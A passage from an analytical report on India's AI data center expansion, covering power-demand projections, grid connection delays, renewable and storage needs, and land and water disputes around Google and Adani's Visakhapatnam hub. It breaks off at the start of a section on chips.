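Industry's lobbying to change the law, however, suggests that companies expect to use the holiday, since they rarely lobby over the details of a benefit they don't plan to use. Nasscom pressed for an exemption that companies could use without approvals, and other businesses told the government that the ownership rule was too restrictive. The holiday probably has the most influence on what companies run in their Indian data centers. It gives a company that has already decided to build for Indian customers a reason to add capacity for customers abroad. Evidence of this would be foreign workloads running in India, which investment pledges do not measure.

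## Electricity supply and grid connections

India's power ministry told Parliament on July 27, 2026, that AI data centers will add 26.3 GW of demand to the grid by the financial year 2031–32, according to ANI's *AI Data Centre Boom to Drive 26.3 GW Power Demand, Renewables Lead* (2026). In October, Ghanshyam Prasad, chair of the Central Electricity Authority (CEA), which plans India's power system, put data centers at less than 2 GW, according to Webindia123's *India's data-centre capacity may surge* (2026). India can probably generate enough electricity for the data centers that companies actually build. It will be harder to deliver that electricity to a few crowded cities on time and to supply it at night without burning more coal.

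### How the projection grew

The Ministry of Power's projection of data centre power demand in 2031–32 almost quintupled in less than a year and a half. In February 2025, the ministry's *Regarding the power demand of operational and upcoming data centres in India* (2025) listed 22 projects totalling 5.64 GW. The projection had reached 13.56 GW by December, according to KNN India's *Data Centres Consume 1 GW Power, Demand Seen Rising Over 13 GW* (2025). The February list included only 200 MW for Visakhapatnam, where Google later requested more than ten times as much for its hub.

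The July figure is based on data center projects that companies have proposed to state governments, according to Energetica India's *India’s AI Data Centre Boom Set to Add 26.3 GW Load* (2026). BTW Media's *India projects 26.3GW AI data centre load by 2032* also describes the projects as proposals. Neither account mentions a reduction in the total for projects that fail. A company may also approach several states before it chooses a site, so the total could include the same data center more than once.

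This helps explain why the projection is so much higher than private forecasts, such as Crisil's 7.5 GW by March 2030. Part of the difference may also come from cooling and other overheads, which grid planners have to include. At Sen's ratio of 1.6, a 26.3 GW grid load would support about 16.4 GW of computers.

The official projection also runs two years longer than Crisil's. India would still have to add more than 5 GW a year to get from 7.5 GW in March 2030 to about 18 GW in March 2032, compared with the less than 0.4 GW it added in 2025.

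At JLL's prices, 16.4 GW of working data centers would cost about $410 billion, about twice the government's investment target. The target of $200 billion would buy 8 GW, which would need about 12.8 GW from the grid. The ministry's older projection of 13.56 GW is close to this figure, so it is a better guide to the electricity the target requires.

Other officials have given different figures. According to Webindia123's *India's growing clean energy capacity can support data centre expansion* (2026), Mayank Tewari of the renewable energy ministry expected data centers to need 20 to 23 GW "to begin with", but told ANI that he did not have exact numbers. ThePrint reported that a senior civil servant gave a parliamentary committee an estimate of 4 to 5 GW in four to five years.

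### How much of India's electricity

A data center's load is the power it draws at a given moment, while its energy use also depends on how long it draws that power. If data centers drew 26.3 GW all year, they would use about 230 terawatt-hours (TWh). One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit used on household electricity bills.

India's Central Electricity Authority expects the country to need 3,365 TWh of electricity in 2035–36, with demand growing 6.41% a year, according to Down To Earth's *India's power capacity to double to 1,121 GW by 2035-36*. At that rate, demand would be about 2,620 TWh in 2031–32. The data centers' share depends on how much of their grid connections' capacity companies use.

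| Average use of the 26.3 GW | Energy per year | Share of India's needs in 2031–32 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 230 TWh | 8.8% |
| 75% | 173 TWh | 6.6% |
| 40% | 92 TWh | 3.5% |

India's data centers seem to run well below full load today. They were using about 1 GW in December 2025, when the country had 1.5 to 1.6 GW of capacity. If that capacity counts only computers, and not cooling and other equipment, the sites could have drawn about 2.5 GW at full load. Empty halls and lightly used servers probably account for most of the difference. AI data centers tend to use their expensive chips more heavily, so it is reasonable to assume that new ones will draw 75% of their full load.

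Prasad said that even at 24 to 26 GW, the data centers' share of total demand was "not going to be much". The ministry expects peak demand, the most power the country draws at any one time, to pass 380 GW in 2031–32, according to S&P Global's *India power sector to face 26 GW load from AI data centers* (2026). If the data centers drew their full load at that peak, they would make up about 7% of demand.

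That is larger than Prasad's words suggest. Webindia123's *Data centres' share in India's electricity use may rise to 2%* (2026) reports that Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government think tank NITI Aayog, put data centers' share of electricity use in the United States and Europe at 2 to 5%. He expected India's share to rise from about 0.5% to between 1 and 2% over the next decade or so. But 2% of the CEA's forecast for 2035–36 is 67 TWh, enough for about 10 GW of data centers at 75% utilization. His estimate and the 26.3 GW projection can't both be right unless most of the new connection capacity goes unused.

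Prasad's statement is more accurate for the investment target. Spending $200 billion would require 12.8 GW, which at 75% use would consume about 84 TWh a year, or 3% of India's electricity in 2031–32.

Prasad also said the CEA had already included data centers in its plans. The agency's ten-year generation plan, published in March 2026, included them at 13.6 GW in 2032 and 16.4 GW in 2040, according to ThePrint's *Data centre gold rush risks blackouts, central electricity body warns states* (2026). Four months later, the ministry's projection for 2032 was well above the plan's figure for 2040. He may have been referring to newer, unpublished work.

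### Why national supply is not the main obstacle

India had 520.5 GW of generating capacity at the end of January 2026, roughly twice its peak demand. Officials had forecast that demand would peak at 270 GW in the financial year 2025–26, but the actual peak through January was 245 GW, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest. The 25 GW gap is almost as large as the whole data center projection.

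India's existing coal plants could produce more. ICRA reported that coal and other thermal plants ran at an average of 64% of capacity in the first nine months of that financial year. Raising the average for India's 228 GW of coal plants from 64% to 75% would yield another 25 GW, averaged over the year. However, much of the unused capacity is at midday, when solar power is plentiful, and less is available in the evening.

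New plants are also opening quickly. India added about 116 GW of renewable capacity and 21 GW of coal capacity between April 2023 and June 2026. But capacity is a poor guide to output, because solar panels produce nothing at night and wind turbines often stand still. Solar and wind made up 37% of India's capacity but generated only 13% of its electricity, according to PRS Legislative Research, an Indian group that briefs lawmakers.

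Limits on electricity supply are tighter locally than nationally. In Hyderabad, Delhi and Mumbai, peak demand ranges from a few gigawatts to about 8 GW, so a single data center of 100 to 500 MW can add several percent to a city's peak, according to Power Line's *Powering the AI Era* (2025). Outlook Business' *Will AI and Cloud Growth Push India's Data Centres to the Edge* quotes Sunil Gupta, who runs the Indian data center company Yotta, as saying the load on transmission lines and substations in the main hubs had become "extremely high". Gupta's company needs connections in those cities, so he has an interest in more grid spending but also direct experience of the problem.

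The Central Electricity Authority (CEA) told states with many data centers to forecast their demand, plan enough generation and strengthen their networks, according to officials in three of those states who spoke to ThePrint in April.

Data centers can also disturb the grid by changing their demand suddenly. Jitesh Patil, head of a power distribution company in the state of Telangana, told ThePrint that a surge could reach half a gigawatt and trip the network if planners had not prepared for it. Demand can also drop dangerously fast, because many data centers may switch to backup power at once when a fault briefly lowers the voltage. Power Line described such events in the United States, where gigawatts of demand disappeared within seconds and left the grid with too much power. At the February summit, Samir Chandra Saxena, head of India's national grid operator, warned about spiky data center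 loads. Batteries at the sites can smooth these swings, but they add to the cost.

### Connecting one data center

At Sen's ratio, a data center with 100 MW of computers in Navi Mumbai, across the harbor from Mumbai, would need a connection of about 160 MW. That is too much for the street cables that supply shops and apartment blocks, so the site would need its own substation and a high-voltage line. Patil said data centers in Telangana need lines of at least 132 kilovolts (kV). A higher voltage lets a line carry more power with smaller losses.

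To connect a data center, a company first applies to the local network owner or the state's transmission utility. Some very large users can apply instead for access to the interstate grid, the long-distance lines that link the states. Engineers check whether nearby lines and transformers can carry the extra load and, if not, what the utility must add. According to Power Peak Digest's *Power Sector News Roundup for April 13, 2026* (2026), a procedure issued in April 2026 for the interstate grid provides for monthly processing and a decision within 60 to 90 days, depending on how much new equipment the connection needs. Applicants must also provide bank guarantees, which they can lose if they don't follow through.

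Construction takes much longer than the paperwork.

| Stage or project | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Decision on access to the interstate grid | 2 to 3 months |
| Dedicated substation connection of more than 100 MW in Navi Mumbai | 18 to 36 months |
| 110 kV connection for a Mumbai oil refinery | About 24 months |
| Reliance's 168 MW building for Meta | Up to 24 months |
| First phase of Google's hub in Visakhapatnam | 24 to 30 months |

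Deccan Chronicle's guest article *What India Can Learn from the US About Data Centres* (2026) gives the range for Navi Mumbai, and Free Press Journal's *Tata Power And BPCL To Jointly Invest ₹250 Crore* gives the refinery's schedule. A company that applies for power when it buys the land could have its connection and building ready at about the same time. If the connection takes the full 36 months and the building takes 24, the finished data center will have no grid power for a year.

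These times assume that the wider network can supply the new substation. If the lines into the city are already full, the utility must also reinforce them, and a single customer has little control over that schedule. Each new line needs a route, land for its towers and several permits.

State governments promise to handle data center permits through a single office. Developers still report delays in getting land, building approval, fire clearance and grid connections, according to Systemiq's *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026).

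### New lines and new connection rules

India plans to spend about ₹9.16 lakh crore (roughly $96 billion) on its transmission system between 2022 and 2032. The spending is mainly to meet general growth in demand and support the spread of renewable power, and data centers account for only a small part of it. In July 2026, 154 interstate projects were under construction, with nearly 40,000 circuit kilometers of line, a measure that counts each circuit on a tower separately. The states were building another 30,000 circuit kilometers at 220 kV and above.

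In 2024–25, India completed only 58% of the transmission lines it had targeted, according to PRS. PRS also noted that the industry depends on imports of critical materials. If builders keep missing their targets by that much, some of the power plants and data centers planned for 2032 will be ready before their transmission lines are.

On September 30 the cabinet approved the third phase of the Green Energy Corridor, for ₹1.86 trillion (about $20 billion). It will strengthen networks within states to carry up to 135 GW of renewable power and add 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of battery storage, as Puja Das (2026) reported in *GEC III*. Das questioned whether builders could add lines and storage as fast as developers add solar and wind farms, since the previous phase still faced problems. The new phase runs to 2032–33, a year beyond the ministry's data center projection. Its batteries could supply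 26.3 GW for just under two hours.

The Central Electricity Regulatory Commission, which sets the rules for the interstate grid, amended its connection regulations on November 11. Most of the changes concern power plants and storage, but they could indirectly help data centers by freeing room on the lines. A developer whose connection has slipped by two years or more can now give up its place, but it must withdraw completely and forfeit the application fee, according to Headwaters Wire's *Indian regulator issues fourth amendment to grid connectivity regulations* (2026).

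Another change lets renewable plants and storage sites of at least 50 MW apply for access to other substations during non-solar hours only. Lines from solar farms carry little power after sunset, so batteries and wind farms can use them instead of new lines. Substations that collect renewable power have 176 GW of spare capacity during non-solar hours, and developers have applied for 105 GW of it, according to Power Peak Digest's *Regulatory Digest April Edition* (2026).

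The regulator's May draft proposed letting a large user on a state network also connect to the interstate grid, with the state utility's consent, according to Mondaq's *CERC issues Draft CERC (Connectivity and General Network Access)*. A second connection would give a data center a backup if the first one failed. Headwaters Wire's account of the final amendment does not mention this change, so it may have been dropped.

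### Mumbai's grid

Mumbai and Navi Mumbai have about half of India's data center capacity, so the area's power network matters more to the industry than any other. Tata Power, one of Mumbai's electricity suppliers, has a ₹15,000 crore (about $1.6 billion) plan to expand the network. It is upgrading its 110 kV and 220 kV lines, building new receiving stations and working on a 400 kV ring, according to Business Standard's *Tata Power builds diversified energy pipeline to tap data centre growth* (2026). A ring can feed a substation from two directions, so a single broken line need not cut off the substation's customers.

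Tata Power also advertises more than 2.8 GW of data center business, but only part of this is demand for electricity. The total has three parts:

- About 430 MW is new load that the company expects on its own distribution network.
- Another 1,236 MW is "transmission-linked opportunities", which may include lines or connections for sites that buy their power elsewhere.
- The remaining 1,150 MW is renewable generating capacity under discussion with customers.

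The renewable part counts the maximum output of power plants rather than data center demand. If those plants ran at an average of 25% of capacity, their average output would be less than 290 MW. One project could also appear in all three parts if Tata Power connects it, distributes its electricity and sells it solar power. The most reliable figure for new demand on Tata Power's own network is therefore 430 MW, about 15% of the headline total.

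In August 2026, Adani Energy Solutions won a contract for a transmission line that will bring up to 4.5 GW of renewable power from the southern state of Karnataka to Pune and the Mumbai region, according to Enerdata's *Adani wins transmission project for 4.5 GW in Maharashtra (India)* (2026). Data centers will have to share that power with homes, railways and factories, and it will still have to pass through local substations.

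### Running on sun and wind

The power ministry expects renewable energy to be the main source for the new data centers. This is fairly easy to achieve over a whole year, but much harder hour by hour. A company can buy as much solar power in a year as its data center consumes and call the site fully renewable, even though the site may still run mostly on coal at night.

A data center drawing a constant 1 GW uses 24 GWh a day. A solar farm in a good Indian location produces about 25% of its theoretical maximum over the year, or 6 GWh a day for each gigawatt of panels. Matching the data center's use over a year therefore takes 4 GW of panels.

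A 1 GW data center running on solar power also needs batteries for the night. If the panels can meet the full load for ten hours a day, the batteries must supply 14 GWh over the other 14 hours. If 15% of the stored electricity is lost, the data center needs about 4.4 GW of panels. At that rate, a constant load of 26.3 GW would need about 116 GW of panels and 370 GWh of storage. India had 168 GW of solar capacity in August 2026, after years of rapid growth.

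These figures are for an average day. During the monsoon, clouds can cut solar output for many days in a row, and batteries sized for one night would run out. Wind helps because in India it is strongest during the monsoon and often blows after dark. A mix of solar, wind and storage is usually cheaper than solar and batteries alone. Covering the last few percent of hours is still expensive, so most data centers will keep a grid connection.

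Prasad said storage was "not an issue" and would arrive very soon. His agency's plan calls for 888 GWh of storage by 2035–36, according to Power Line's *National Generation Adequacy Plan (2026-27 to 2035-36)* (2026). This would consist of batteries and pumped hydro, which pumps water uphill and releases it later through turbines. Running 26.3 GW of data centers through the night on solar power alone would take about two-fifths of the planned storage.

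Rules to speed up the building of electricity storage were still incomplete in late 2026. The Central Electricity Authority's *Technical Standards for Construction of Electric Plants and Electric Lines* (2026), a September draft, would require large solar and wind plants that open after July 1, 2027 to have storage that can supply at least 10% of their capacity for two hours. For a 100 MW solar plant, that means 20 MWh, about 3% of what it generates on an average day. This would help meet demand in the early evening but could not power a data center through the night. The government also planned to make power distributors buy storage under rules due by March 2027, but had not decided how much, according to Business Standard's *Govt plans mandatory energy storage rules for power distributors by March* (2026).

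### Coal, nuclear power and generation on site

For the next several years, coal will supply much of the electricity that data centers use at night. It provided about 69% of India's power in 2025–26 through January, and the CEA expects coal capacity to grow from 228 GW to 315 GW by 2035–36.

Indian coal plants emit roughly one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If the data centers in the ministry's projection used 173 TWh a year from a grid that was still 69% coal, they would cause about 120 million tonnes of emissions a year, or around 4% of India's current total. On the same grid, the data centers that $200 billion would buy would cause about 58 million tonnes. Both figures should fall as the grid adds renewable power, but data centers run all night, when solar power can't replace coal without storage.

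Nuclear reactors run day and night without these emissions, and Karandikar mentioned them as a possible source. New reactors will come too late for most of the data centers planned by 2032. The CEA expects nuclear capacity to grow from 8.8 GW to 22 GW by 2035–36, according to Power Peak Digest, and the whole country will share the additional output.

Some American data center companies avoid waiting for a grid connection by burning natural gas on site. Fuel prices make this unattractive in India. S&P Global reported that liquefied natural gas delivered to India's west coast cost about $21 per million British thermal units in late July 2026. An efficient gas plant needs about seven million British thermal units to produce a megawatt-hour, so the fuel alone would cost nearly 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

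Diesel generators at Indian data centers are meant only for short outages, and the power supply in the main states is reliable enough for this to work. The head of a distribution company in Andhra Pradesh told ThePrint that the state supplied power for 23 hours and 40 minutes a day. Backup equipment has to cover the other 20 minutes, though large sites usually avoid many of these cuts by using dedicated high-voltage lines.

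In the Central Electricity Authority's plan for 2035–36, generation has a 0.18% probability of falling short of demand, or about 16 hours a year. Utilities would cut off only some customers in those hours, and data centers could be among the last to lose power. The estimate excludes cable and transformer failures near a data center, which backup equipment has to handle.

### Prices and who pays for the grid

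Electricity is a large expense for a data center, but the computers cost more. A site with 1 GW of computers would use about 10.5 TWh a year if it ran at 75% of its maximum load. At an assumed price of ₹7 (about 7 cents) per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost roughly $780 million a year, compared with about $4 billion a year for the computers.

A late connection can therefore hurt a developer more than a somewhat higher electricity price. The developer in the earlier example, with $3.5 billion in debt, would pay $315 million in interest during a year of waiting, as much as a 40% increase in the electricity price would cost over one year. It would also lose a year's rent.

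Companies can lower their electricity costs by owning part of a power plant, which Indian law calls captive generation. The users must own at least 26% of the plant and consume at least 51% of its output. They then avoid surcharges that other large customers pay when they buy power from someone other than the local distributor. Since April 1, 2026, each user can claim this benefit only up to the share of output that matches its ownership. If a data center's stake entitles it to 300 GWh a year and it takes 350 GWh, it pays surcharges on the other 50 GWh.

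The surcharges exist because Indian states usually charge businesses more than it costs to supply them, so that farmers and many households can pay less. A data center that buys from the distributor at the ordinary business rate contributes to this subsidy. If it buys elsewhere without the surcharge, the distributor loses that income, and many distributors already lose money. Data centers could therefore raise or lower other customers' bills, depending on how they buy power.

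The cost of new lines raises the same issue. A customer often pays for at least part of the equipment that serves it alone. Tata Power and the owner of the Mumbai refinery, for example, are sharing a cost of ₹250 crore (about $26 million). Utilities usually recover the cost of the wider network from all their customers. Infrastructure Today's *Managing India's Data Centre Surge* reported that household bills in Ireland rose partly to pay for grid upgrades that mostly benefited data center developers, and argued that regulators should treat data centers as a separate class of customer.

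The Indian government says it wants to keep data centers from raising electricity prices for consumers. On October 14, Jitin Prasada announced a national data center policy and said data centers in some countries had pushed up what consumers pay for electricity, according to Business Standard's *Govt to roll out data centre policy as concerns grow* (2026). He did not say what the policy would contain or when it would appear.

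The uncertainty about the 26.3 GW projection makes such a policy more important. If utilities build for every proposed data center and companies cancel half of them, other customers will pay for lines that carry little power. If they wait for firm orders instead, the projects that go ahead will face longer delays. Larger deposits, or contracts that make developers pay for a minimum capacity whether or not they use it, would shift more of the risk to the companies and discourage them from proposing sites they don't expect to build.

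## Land, water and local objections

India has enough land for the roughly 8 GW of data centers that $200 billion would buy at JLL's prices. Companies have proposed that much capacity around Visakhapatnam alone, on about 2,600 acres (10.5 square kilometers). Plots near power, fiber and water are much scarcer, and people often farm them, live on them or depend on their water. Such conflicts have led to litigation over Google's hub.

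### What makes a site usable

Companies look for places that have high-voltage lines, cable routes and water, according to BehanBox's *‘Distributing Land Like Candy’* (2026). Visakhapatnam has undersea cables, reservoirs and the strong transmission network that serves its steel plant. A large campus also needs a single stretch of land so that its buildings can share a substation and short, fast links between servers. Many of the best-connected sites are at risk of flooding because undersea cables land on the coast. A cyclone badly damaged Visakhapatnam in 2014, and floods shut down much of Chennai a year later. Builders can raise the ground or put the equipment on upper floors, but this adds to the cost.

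*Oppose Setting up of 6.5 GW AI Data Centers in Visakhapatnam*, a campaign website from Stop Dirty Data Centers, lists the land and capacity of 14 projects in the area, based on public announcements. The table shows the larger projects with clear figures, along with Adani's project in Odisha.

| Project | Capacity (GW) | Land (acres) | Acres per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sify and Meta, Paradesipalem | 0.55 | 50 | 91 |
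| Google and Adani, Rambilli | 1.0 | 175 | 175 |
| Adani, Odisha | 1.0 | 250 | 250 |
| Google and Adani, Tarluvada | 1.0 | 267 | 267 |
| Google and Adani, Adavivaram | 0.51 | 165 | 323 |
| ReNew, Makavarapalem | 1.0 | 433 | 433 |
| Reliance, Bhogapuram | 1.5 | 855 | 570 |

The campaign's full list averages about 325 acres per gigawatt. Taller buildings need less land, and some companies probably want room to expand. Google's three sites total 2.5 GW in this table, but the company has announced only about 1 GW. The larger figure may include cooling and later phases. If Google installs only 1 GW of computers, it will use about 600 acres per gigawatt.

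Solar farms need far more land than the data centers they supply. Matching a 1 GW data center's yearly electricity use would take 4 GW of panels, which would cover 16,000 acres at about four acres per megawatt. The panels can be hundreds of kilometers from the data center.

### How states assemble land and what they pay

If a company tried to buy hundreds of adjoining acres from small farmers, a few refusals could block the purchase. State industrial corporations therefore identify the land, acquire the titles and transfer the whole site to the company.

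Parliament passed a land acquisition law in 2013 to protect people who lose land this way. It requires a social impact study, consent from 70 to 80% of affected families, and compensation of up to four times the market value in rural areas. BehanBox reported that states have found ways to avoid these requirements. Andhra Pradesh exempted projects in industrial corridors from the study and the consent rule, and states can also hand over land they already hold. Researchers told BehanBox that they knew of no documented social impact study for any data center planned or under construction in India.

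At Tarluvada, the largest of Google's sites, the state first identified about 309 acres. According to The Federal, 111 acres were "assigned" land, people occupied another 89 without legal title, and the rest was vacant or unclaimed. Andhra Pradesh gave out the assigned land in the 1970s, about two acres each to landless families, many of them Dalits, who are at the bottom of the Hindu caste order. A 1977 law bars these families from selling the land, so they could not seek a better offer than the state's.

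After farmers asked for more money, the state raised the official land value from ₹1.7 million to ₹2 million an acre and offered two and a half times that, or ₹5 million (about $56,000) an acre. *Giant data centre over land belonging to Dalits sparking protests*, in Bangladesh's The Business Standard, gives this formula. Farmers were also due a fifth of an acre for each acre they gave up, an outsourced job, a shop in a new complex and a small housing plot, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Land acquisition for Google picks up in Tarluwada*.

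Land that owners can sell freely costs much more. One builder had asked ₹15 million for an acre near Tarluvada before Google's announcement and had offers of about ₹20 million afterward, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google data scaling up land prices in Vizag*. The state's cash offer was a third of the earlier price. The fifth of an acre offered as replacement land could be worth another ₹4 million at the later price, if its location is as good.

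The compensation looks more generous when compared with what the land earned. A displaced farmer told BehanBox that two acres of cashew and mango trees had brought in about ₹80,000 an acre each year after costs. The compensation equals more than 60 years of that income. But it would buy at most a third of an acre nearby, and the family also lost the vegetables it grew between the trees. Some farmers may have received less than the announced rate. New Vision reported that Chandala Sadamma told AFP the payment for a two-acre plot was a little over $82,000. That is roughly a quarter below the announced rate.

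Most of Tarluvada's farmers accepted the offer, though The Federal reported that one group of Dalit farmers had protested for three months. In July 2026, some Dalit families were still demanding payment. People who farm land without owning it are in a weaker position. BehanBox reported that tenant farmers without formal title received nothing when Andhra Pradesh assembled land for its new capital, Amaravati.

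### How cooling uses water

Most data centers that use a lot of water lose it through evaporation. Warm water from the building runs through a cooling tower, where part of it evaporates and carries heat away. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat this way evaporates about 1.5 liters. Operators also drain some water regularly to keep salts from building up, which raises the total to nearly 2 liters.

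The alternative is to blow outdoor air over sealed coils, as a household air conditioner does. Down To Earth's *India’s digital thirst* notes that these air-cooled systems use little or no water.

| Cooling method | Water per kilowatt-hour of heat | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporative towers | 1.5 to 2 liters | Low |
| Closed loop with air-cooled chillers | Almost none after the first filling | Higher, especially on hot days |
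| Liquid cooling at the chip | Almost none if fans cool the liquid, up to 2 liters if towers do | Often lower than chilled air |

Liquid cooling carries heat away from the chips in a closed loop. To remove that heat from the site, the operator can cool the liquid with either fans or evaporating water. Because the liquid can be fairly warm and still cool the chips, fans alone are enough in many climates.

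Cooling with less water usually takes more electricity. If air cooling adds a load equal to 10% of the computers' power, a 1 GW data center would need another 100 MW, which would cost about $65 million a year at ₹7 per kilowatt-hour. Some of the water use would also move to coal plants, which evaporate water too. At about 3 liters per kilowatt-hour of coal power, supplying the extra 100 MW from India's current grid would take about 5 million liters a day.

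Coastal sites could use desalinated seawater instead. Desalination takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 liters, so producing 40 million liters a day, enough for a 1 GW site with evaporative cooling, would require about 6 MW. That is far less than air cooling would use. But someone would have to build the plant and dispose of the salty waste without harming the coast.

### Google's hub and Visakhapatnam's water

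Visakhapatnam receives 410 million liters of water a day and needs 480 million, according to government figures that AsiaOne reported. The city often rations water.

A speaker at a public meeting in Visakhapatnam estimated that a water-cooled 1 GW data center would use about 40 million liters a day, according to NYOOOZ's *Visakhapatnam data-centre debate puts water and power readiness in focus* (2026). At a constant load, that is 1.7 liters per kilowatt-hour, about the amount expected from the physics of evaporation. Such a site would take a tenth of the city's supply if it drew on the same sources, and the daily shortage would grow from 70 million to 110 million liters.

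Google and Adani say they will use air cooling instead of water cooling. The two data center parks at Tarluvada and Rambilli will together need about 500,000 liters of water a day, according to The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre*. That is 0.1% of Vizag's supply or, by BehanBox's figures, about what 1,600 households use. One gigawatt of water-cooled data center capacity would need 80 times as much.

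The campaign's estimate of 200 million liters of water a day for all the projects around Visakhapatnam is probably too high. It applies one liter per kilowatt-hour to 8 GW, including the 2.5 GW that Google and Adani plan to cool with air. Leaving those sites out lowers the figure to about 130 million liters a day, and air cooling at other sites would lower it further.

### National estimates

ICICI Securities expects Indian data centers' water use to rise from 150 billion liters in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030, according to *India Rises as Global Data Centre Hub Amid US, Europe Capacity Crunch*. ANI's summary gives no method for these estimates, and the 2025 figure is far too high for cooling alone. India's data centers drew roughly 1 GW in December 2025, and evaporative cooling for that load would use about 18 billion liters a year at 2 liters per kilowatt-hour. The brokerage may have included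 water that evaporates at power stations and hydropower reservoirs.

The growth rate for water use is more plausible than the starting figure. Forecasters expect data center capacity to at least quadruple by 2030, but water use could rise only 2.4 times if each new gigawatt used less water than the old ones.

Reports by the Indian data center operators Sify and CtrlS don't give water figures for individual sites, so residents can't use them to check what a nearby data center consumes. Sify, which has about 200 MW of AI-ready data centers, reported taking in 6.1 billion liters of water in 2023–24 and 0.3 billion the next year, according to Down To Earth. A 95% fall in one year looks more like an error or a change in what the company counted than a real saving. CtrlS reported using 0.4 billion liters in 2023–24.

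More than half of India's data centers are in water-stressed regions, according to ICICI Securities. This figure counts buildings rather than capacity, but the largest hubs also have water problems. Chennai's main reservoirs ran almost dry in 2019, and Bengaluru had a severe shortage in 2024. Mumbai, with half the country's capacity, depends on lakes that the monsoon refills once a year. National totals for data center water use are a poor guide to the risk in such places, because even a data center that uses a modest amount of water can worsen a shortage in a dry month.

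### The dispute over Google's hub

India's environmental approval process has no separate category for data centers, as Mongabay India's *India bets on data centres even as water, energy use concerns mount* (2026) points out. Andhra Pradesh's environmental authority assessed Google's sites as construction projects in Category B2, which requires neither a full impact study nor a public hearing. It cleared the Tarluvada and Rambilli sites on April 18, 2026, nine days after receiving the application for Tarluvada.

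In *Flawed environmental clearances for Vizag Data Centre Projects must be revoked* (2026), E.A.S. Sarma, a former senior official in India's power and finance ministries, asked the national environment ministry to revoke the projects' clearances. Sarma argued that the sites were parts of one project and needed a single comprehensive assessment. The Human Rights Forum, a local campaign group, brought three cases in the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court. The group objected to the use of a rural drinking-water scheme and said that reserve forest covered 90% of the Tarluvada site.

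The third site, Adavivaram, has drawn the most specific objections. Adani plans a 512 MW data center there for ₹17,700 crore (about $1.9 billion), a price too low to include the computers. The site is just uphill from the Mudasarlova reservoir, which supplies drinking water to Visakhapatnam. Boddu Ganga Rao, a former city councillor, appealed against the environmental clearance granted on June 10. Thyagarajan's *NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance* summarizes the appeal's claims: digging could block seven streams that feed the reservoir, nobody had independently studied the effect on its water, and a wildlife sanctuary is only 750 meters away. BehanBox obtained satellite images showing land being cleared in February, months before the application for environmental clearance.

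In a separate petition to the state's high court, Bolisetty Satyanarayana of the water conservation group Jal Biradari says the 160 acres at Adavivaram belong to a Hindu temple. He wants construction to stop until the state completes full environmental studies, Pratap reported in *Google-Adani data centre will not affect environment*. His lawyer also argued that the clearance covers building a data center but not operating it, according to Outlook Business' *Andhra HC seeks clarity on clearances*.

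The state disputes the claim about temple land, and told the court on August 24 that it was acting within the law and taking care to protect the environment. It told Reuters that the sanctuary was farther away than the law requires, and that the data centers would not use the nearby reservoir or water meant for homes or rural areas. Deccan Chronicle's *Deliberate Misinformation on Vizag Data Centres' Environmental, Water Requirements* (2026) reported that Nara Lokesh, the state's technology minister, called the claims about water deliberate misinformation. Google promised air cooling and measures to reduce noise.

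The state has not explained the water supply consistently. Tarluvada's village head said officials had promised to leave local groundwater alone and bring water from elsewhere, including the Gambhiram reservoir, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google picks Turlawada in Vizag*. The activist group Green Visakha says the state also guaranteed the project water for 20 years. If the data centers use only 500,000 liters a day, the source matters little. But residents have only the companies' assurance that use will stay at that level, and a legal limit would protect them better.

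Earthworks could block the Mudasarlova streams even if the finished data center uses little water, so air cooling does not resolve the objection about them. Jahnavi and Raju report in *At Vizag people's convention on AI data centres* that the reservoir had nearly dried up by September. Rainfall was low, so the data center can't have been the only cause, but the city can't easily spare the water the reservoir collects in wetter years. An independent study of the catchment could establish how serious the risk is.

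Jahnavi and Raju reported that authorities had tried to remove critical posts from social media, and that police had detained left-wing politicians on their way to meet Dalit residents who had lost land. In October, AFP covered a meeting of about 150 people in the city, where campaigners demanded that the state stop approving data centers until independent assessments were public.

Both cases were still pending in the fall. On September 14, Verma (2026) reported on the high court petition in *PIL In AP High Court Challenges Google-Adani Data Centre Project At Visakhapatnam*. In October, the National Green Tribunal asked the central government to respond to Ganga Rao's appeal and set a hearing for October 26. As of early December, neither court appears to have ordered a halt to construction.

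### Objections at other sites

In November 2026, two farmers who opposed Reliance's proposed data center at Bhogapuram, north of Visakhapatnam, won seats in local elections as independents. Meenakshi and Singaravel write in *From US midterms to AP local body polls* that no political party had been willing to take up the issue. The winners hold only ward seats, but their success could encourage other candidates.

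Residents of Thane, near Mumbai, have protested against a data center project backed by Amazon, also over water and public resources, Hindustan Times reported in August. BehanBox described further disputes:

- In Mekaguda, in Telangana, a communist party said farmers had received ₹770,000 for land worth more than ₹10 million.
- In Mumbai, the demolition of 504 homes in a Dalit settlement preceded a developer's plan to expand a data center complex there.
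- Near Chennai, objections concern building in the wetlands of Ennore Creek.

### Crisil's list and the case for national rules

In October 2026, Ashish Mittal of Crisil Intelligence, the research and consulting arm of the rating agency Crisil, named grid connections, site location and water as the main obstacles for data centers. Mittal wanted state governments to help developers get all three faster, and said the industry needed more support rather than new reforms, according to Webindia123's *Grid connectivity, land and water availability key hurdles*. Mittal also expected newer technology to reduce water and power use.

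Faster approval would help developers but could make disputes like the one in Visakhapatnam more common. The state approved two of Google's sites in days, and much of the later litigation is about what the state did not study.

Critics say India needs one set of national rules for data centers. A guest article in the Deccan Chronicle argued in July that the country had no single framework for their effects on energy, water and the grid, because growth had followed separate state incentives and agreements. States that compete for the same project have little reason to impose strict water limits. National rules could set the same minimum standards for every state and require regulators to consider the combined effect of several data centers in one area.

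The central government has moved partway toward this position. The power ministry began consulting developers and utilities in July on a plan for the industry's electricity demand, and the national policy that Jitin Prasada announced in October could also cover water. States make most decisions about land and water, but a national policy could still require every large data center to publish its water use. This would cost operators little and would not slow construction.

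## Chips, servers and the government's shared computing pool

Computers are the largest cost of an AI data center, and India imports nearly all the advanced chips inside them. If the country attracts $200 billion, $160 billion of it will be spent on computing equipment, and most of that will go to foreign chip and server companies. The government also runs a shared pool of more than 38,000 GPUs, which Indian startups and researchers can rent at a subsidized price. The pool has roughly 3% of the computing power of one modern 1 GW site, but Indian users have not used all of its capacity.

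### How many chips a gigawatt can power

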